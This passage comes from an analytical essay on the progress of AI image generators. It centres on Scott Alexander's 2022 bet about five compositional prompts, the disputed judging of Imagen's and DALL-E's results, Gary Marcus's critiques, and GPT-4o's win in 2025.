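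Irpan wrote six months after DALL-E 2's unveiling and mentions the state fair prize and the website bans, so the public excitement may have influenced his view. Forecasts from before April 2022 would be better evidence, but they are scarce. The closest is an essay from about January 2022 in which Morris expressed surprise at the pace of 2021. *The recent rise of diffusion models*, a post by the company deepsense.ai that seems to date from 2022, describes a year and a half of excitement for fans of generative modelling, which would have begun around the time of the first DALL-E. These people were also impressed, but over a longer period than the public.

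Irpan's forecasts have held up fairly well. He expected at least two more years of obvious improvements, and thought that generators for video and other media would reach the wider public in a year or two. In the 2025 retrospective *The Turning Point in Image Generation*, researcher Haofan Wang names OpenAI's video generator Sora as the first to show what more computing could do for video. OpenAI presented Sora in February 2024, sixteen months after Irpan's post.

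Wang also writes that image generators kept improving in 2024, while the developers who had built many tools on Stable Diffusion lost enthusiasm. They built fewer tools on FLUX, a model released that August, even though it was much better at drawing text. He thinks this was partly because the new models had become too large for many individuals to work with.

Pictures may also have impressed people more than text of similar quality would have. In *Hello DALL-E*, Peter Harrison, who directs the Centre for Music and Science at the University of Cambridge, pointed out that most users couldn't have made DALL-E 2's pictures without long training in drawing or painting. But they could have written text like GPT-3's.

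Some experts were unimpressed. In *Horse rides astronaut*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalled testing DALL-E 2 with the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson about a week after its release. The model struggled with a caption about a red basketball with flowers on it in front of a blue one with a similar pattern. It could draw basketballs and flowers but had trouble relating them as the caption described.

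### A bet on five pictures

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ran into the same weakness in May 2022 while designing stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2. He reported in *A Guide To Asking Robots To Design* that it made a good window of Charles Darwin studying finches. But when he asked for a woman in a library with a raven holding a key, it put a window in the library instead of drawing the scene in stained glass, and none of the ravens had a key. He guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems, and expected them to disappear with "a few months of future research".

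The ability to combine several things in the right relations is called compositionality. A commenter named Vitor thought that DALL-E 2's failures went to the heart of what such systems lacked, and that fixing them might be as hard as building a general artificial intelligence. He also reminded Alexander of what he considered an earlier naive forecast, from 2020, about how large language models would be by 2022. In June they bet $100. Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms:

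- On 1 June 2025 they would give five prompts to the best image generator that either of them could get access to, with Alexander choosing which.
- The generator would make ten pictures for each prompt.
- A prompt would count as a success if at least one of its ten pictures was correct in every particular.
- Alexander would win with three successes out of five. If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge.

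Each prompt specified a scene and a style. The scenes were a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth, a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat, a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail, an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball.

These terms were demanding about detail but lenient about reliability. Suppose a generator draws each scene correctly in one picture out of ten, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of success on one prompt is

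1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

and its chance of at least three successes out of five is about 77 per cent. Alexander could probably win with a generator that failed nine times out of ten. The bet tested whether a computer could draw such scenes at all, which is a much lower standard than a person with a deadline would apply.

### Victory after three months

In September 2022, Alexander reported in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had drawn three of the bet's five scenes. Imagen would not draw people, so robots replaced them, and Alexander accepted one robot as a farmer partly because it had a little hat. By his count, Parti, another unreleased Google model, drew two of the scenes, and DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion drew none. He had forgotten to test Midjourney.

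His explanation of the timing closely resembles the visibility explanation of 2022. Google had announced Imagen in May, before the bet, so he reasoned that the ability had probably existed all along and that he had needed three months only to find someone who could run his prompts. He was right only if the unreleased Imagen really had the ability.

Edwin Chen's company Surge AI, which hires people to label data and evaluate AI, asked ten of its workers to judge each picture. Nine accepted the best cat. They split five to five over the best llama, since some took its bell for a globe or weren't sure that it was attached to the animal. None of them thought that the robots looked like farmers, and most of the basketballs looked more orange than red. The company also had workers guess the prompts from the pictures alone. In the published guesses nobody put the bell on the llama's tail, though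 one person saw it around the neck and another saw it hanging from the snout. (Surge AI gave the stake as $3,000, which doesn't match Alexander's terms.)

A second test by the company is more relevant to the pace of progress. Twenty workers compared Imagen's and DALL-E's pictures for the same five prompts, without knowing which model had made each picture. They preferred Imagen's for three prompts and DALL-E's for two, whereas Alexander had given Imagen three and DALL-E none. He and the workers were judging different things, because a picture can be the better of two and still fail the bet. Some details may also have been clearer in Alexander's copies. But on these prompts the workers saw a much smaller improvement from DALL-E to Imagen than he did.

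Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, disputed Alexander's claim to have won his bet. He objected that five prompts were too few, that ten tries at each were too many, and that picking the best result from several models made a fluke more likely. The first two objections are sound. The third has less force against Alexander's claim, because the terms let him choose the model, but it weakens the result as evidence about AI in general.

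Marcus wanted Google to use Winoground, a set of 1,600 test items by Tristan Thrush, Candace Ross, Douwe Kiela and others. Each problem has two pictures and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model has to match each caption to its picture. People got about 90 per cent right, while none of the models the team tested did much better than chance. Winoground's advantage is that a model can't succeed by recognising the words alone. However, it only tests matching, and a model may be better or worse at drawing a scene than at matching it to a caption.

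A reader commenting on Marcus's article suggested why DALL-E 2 handled word order so poorly. It interpreted captions using CLIP, which was trained to match captions to pictures. The words alone, in any order, are usually enough to find the right match, so this training did little to teach CLIP how the words related to one another. Imagen processed captions with a language model trained on large amounts of ordinary text, where word order matters more. This fits Alexander's original guess that a better language model would help, although the workers' preferences suggest that the change had not helped much by 2022.

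Marcus complained that Google had given a friendly blogger an opportunity that it denied to critics. He had asked repeatedly for access to Imagen, and Thrush had waited almost four months for a reply to his offer of help. Alexander answered in *Open Thread 242* that Google had not approached him, and that he had asked around until an employee got permission to run the prompts. He stood by the narrower claim that the pictures were "some evidence" that ordinary progress could improve compositionality.

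Alexander soon withdrew his claim to have won the bet with Vitor. In *Open Thread 245*, he acknowledged that most of the people Chen surveyed thought one or two of the prompts had succeeded, apologised to Vitor, and added the episode to his page of mistakes. He had followed the research closely but overrated a model that outsiders couldn't check by running more prompts. This doesn't fit the visibility explanation, which assumes that people underrate models they can't use.

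### From one success to five

The table shows the main attempts at the five scenes. "Split" means that the judges divided evenly, which did not count as a success.

| Date of test | Generator | Judge | Cat | Farmer | Llama | Raven | Fox | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | no | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 |
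| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | yes | no | split | no | no | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | yes | yes | no | no | no | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander and Gwern | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |

Others, like Alexander, expected faster progress. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 85 people answered *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022). Their combined forecast gave a 90 per cent chance of a win that year, as judged by Chen. Alexander later cited a lower figure of 62 per cent from prediction markets. No model won that year, though the result was only one prompt short. A forecast of 90 per cent should fail one time in ten, so this miss alone doesn't prove that the forecasters were overconfident.

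By then, DALL-E 3, OpenAI's next generator, could reliably draw the easiest scene. Surge AI found that nine of its ten cat pictures satisfied the prompt. But it still couldn't put the bell on the tail, the lipstick on the fox or the key in the raven's mouth. These combinations are unusual, while a cat in a top hat is a common subject for joke pictures. A generator that relies on familiar associations will probably get the cat right more often.

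Alexander might have won his bet by the end of 2024. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave Google's newer model four successes out of five, with only four pictures for each prompt. Alexander later gave a set of Imagen 3's pictures from December three out of five, which would also have been enough to win. He couldn't reach Chen to confirm the result, so he left the bet open.

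On 1 June 2025 a reader made the pictures with GPT-4o, the OpenAI model then available in ChatGPT, and all five scenes were right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. The result was much stronger than the terms required, since a generator that drew each scene correctly one time in ten would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting all five right on the first try.

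AI Impacts' formula is little help in deciding whether GPT-4o was a jump, because the result depends largely on one disputed image of a fox. By Alexander's scores, the best result rose from zero to three in the 30 months from June 2022 to December 2024. The last two successes took six months and would have taken 20 at the earlier rate, so the formula gives a discontinuity of 14 months. If Imagen 3 gets the forum's score of four instead of three, the discontinuity shrinks to a month and a half.

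Both sides misjudged the pace. Alexander's "few months" became about two and a half years, even if Imagen 3 counts as a winner, though that was still within the three years his bet allowed. Vitor was more wrong if he meant that these five scenes would require artificial general intelligence. His more general doubt is harder to dismiss, because GPT-4o still failed when Alexander combined most of the difficulties in one picture. He asked for a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth, and the result was not quite right.

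In July 2025, Marcus congratulated Alexander on winning in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* but rejected his wider conclusion. Marcus had found half a dozen clear failures by GPT-4o in less than an hour, and he predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. The five successes show what a generator can do, even if it also fails on examples picked by a critic. Neither handful of examples gives a success rate.

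DALL-E 2, the first entry in the table, scored zero on these prompts, yet people were already queuing to use it in spring 2022. If it crossed a threshold that spring, people must have wanted something easier than an exact match to a complicated description, such as an attractive picture of one subject or a recognisable joke.

### GPT-4o's pictures: shown in 2024, opened in 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o, the generator that settled the bet, in May 2024 and showed samples of its images, but did not yet let users generate their own. The technology site VentureBeat reported in March 2025 that OpenAI had "finally turned on" image generation for ChatGPT users, including those with free accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) is dated 25 March. (Alexander's post puts this release in May 2025, two months too late.) Within days of the release, people were filling social media with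 photographs that GPT-4o had redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation company.

The order of events resembles that of 2022. OpenAI showed samples of an ability in May 2024 but kept it closed for ten months. The samples caused no craze comparable to the one that followed when people could use it, which supports the visibility explanation.

Before GPT-4o's image generator arrived, ChatGPT users could already get pictures from DALL-E 3 in the same chat window. The new generator was hardly easier to reach, so easier access can't explain the craze for its pictures. The pictures, or what people could do with them, must have been better. This comparison is cleaner than any from the summer of 2022, when models and access changed together.

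An important difference between the two generators was that DALL-E 3 was a separate diffusion model, while GPT-4o makes pictures with the same model that writes its text. Alexander had guessed in 2022 that better language understanding would solve the problem, and the scores are consistent with that, although GPT-4o was much more than a "slightly better" language model. OpenAI presented the change as a gain in usefulness, saying that earlier generators could make surreal and breathtaking scenes but struggled with everyday working images. This implied that generators had just crossed a threshold of usefulness, which DALL-E 2 had supposedly done three years earlier. The two claims are easier to reconcile if different uses have different thresholds.

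It's unclear how much the model improved between May 2024 and March 2025, because OpenAI chose the early samples and outsiders could not run their own prompts. *GPT-ImgEval* (Yan and Ye, 2025) had benchmarked its pictures by April, within weeks of the model opening to the public, but no such test exists for the May 2024 version. If that version could already draw all five of Alexander's scenes, OpenAI had the winning model while outsiders were still arguing over Imagen 3. If it couldn't, some of the excitement in March 2025 was a response to progress made since the early samples.

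The craze also had little to do with the ability the bet measured. A person who wants a family photograph redrawn as a cartoon needs a generator that keeps the faces recognisable and the style consistent. The five prompts tested neither of these, and the person doesn't need a generator that can put a bell on a llama's tail, as one of the prompts required.
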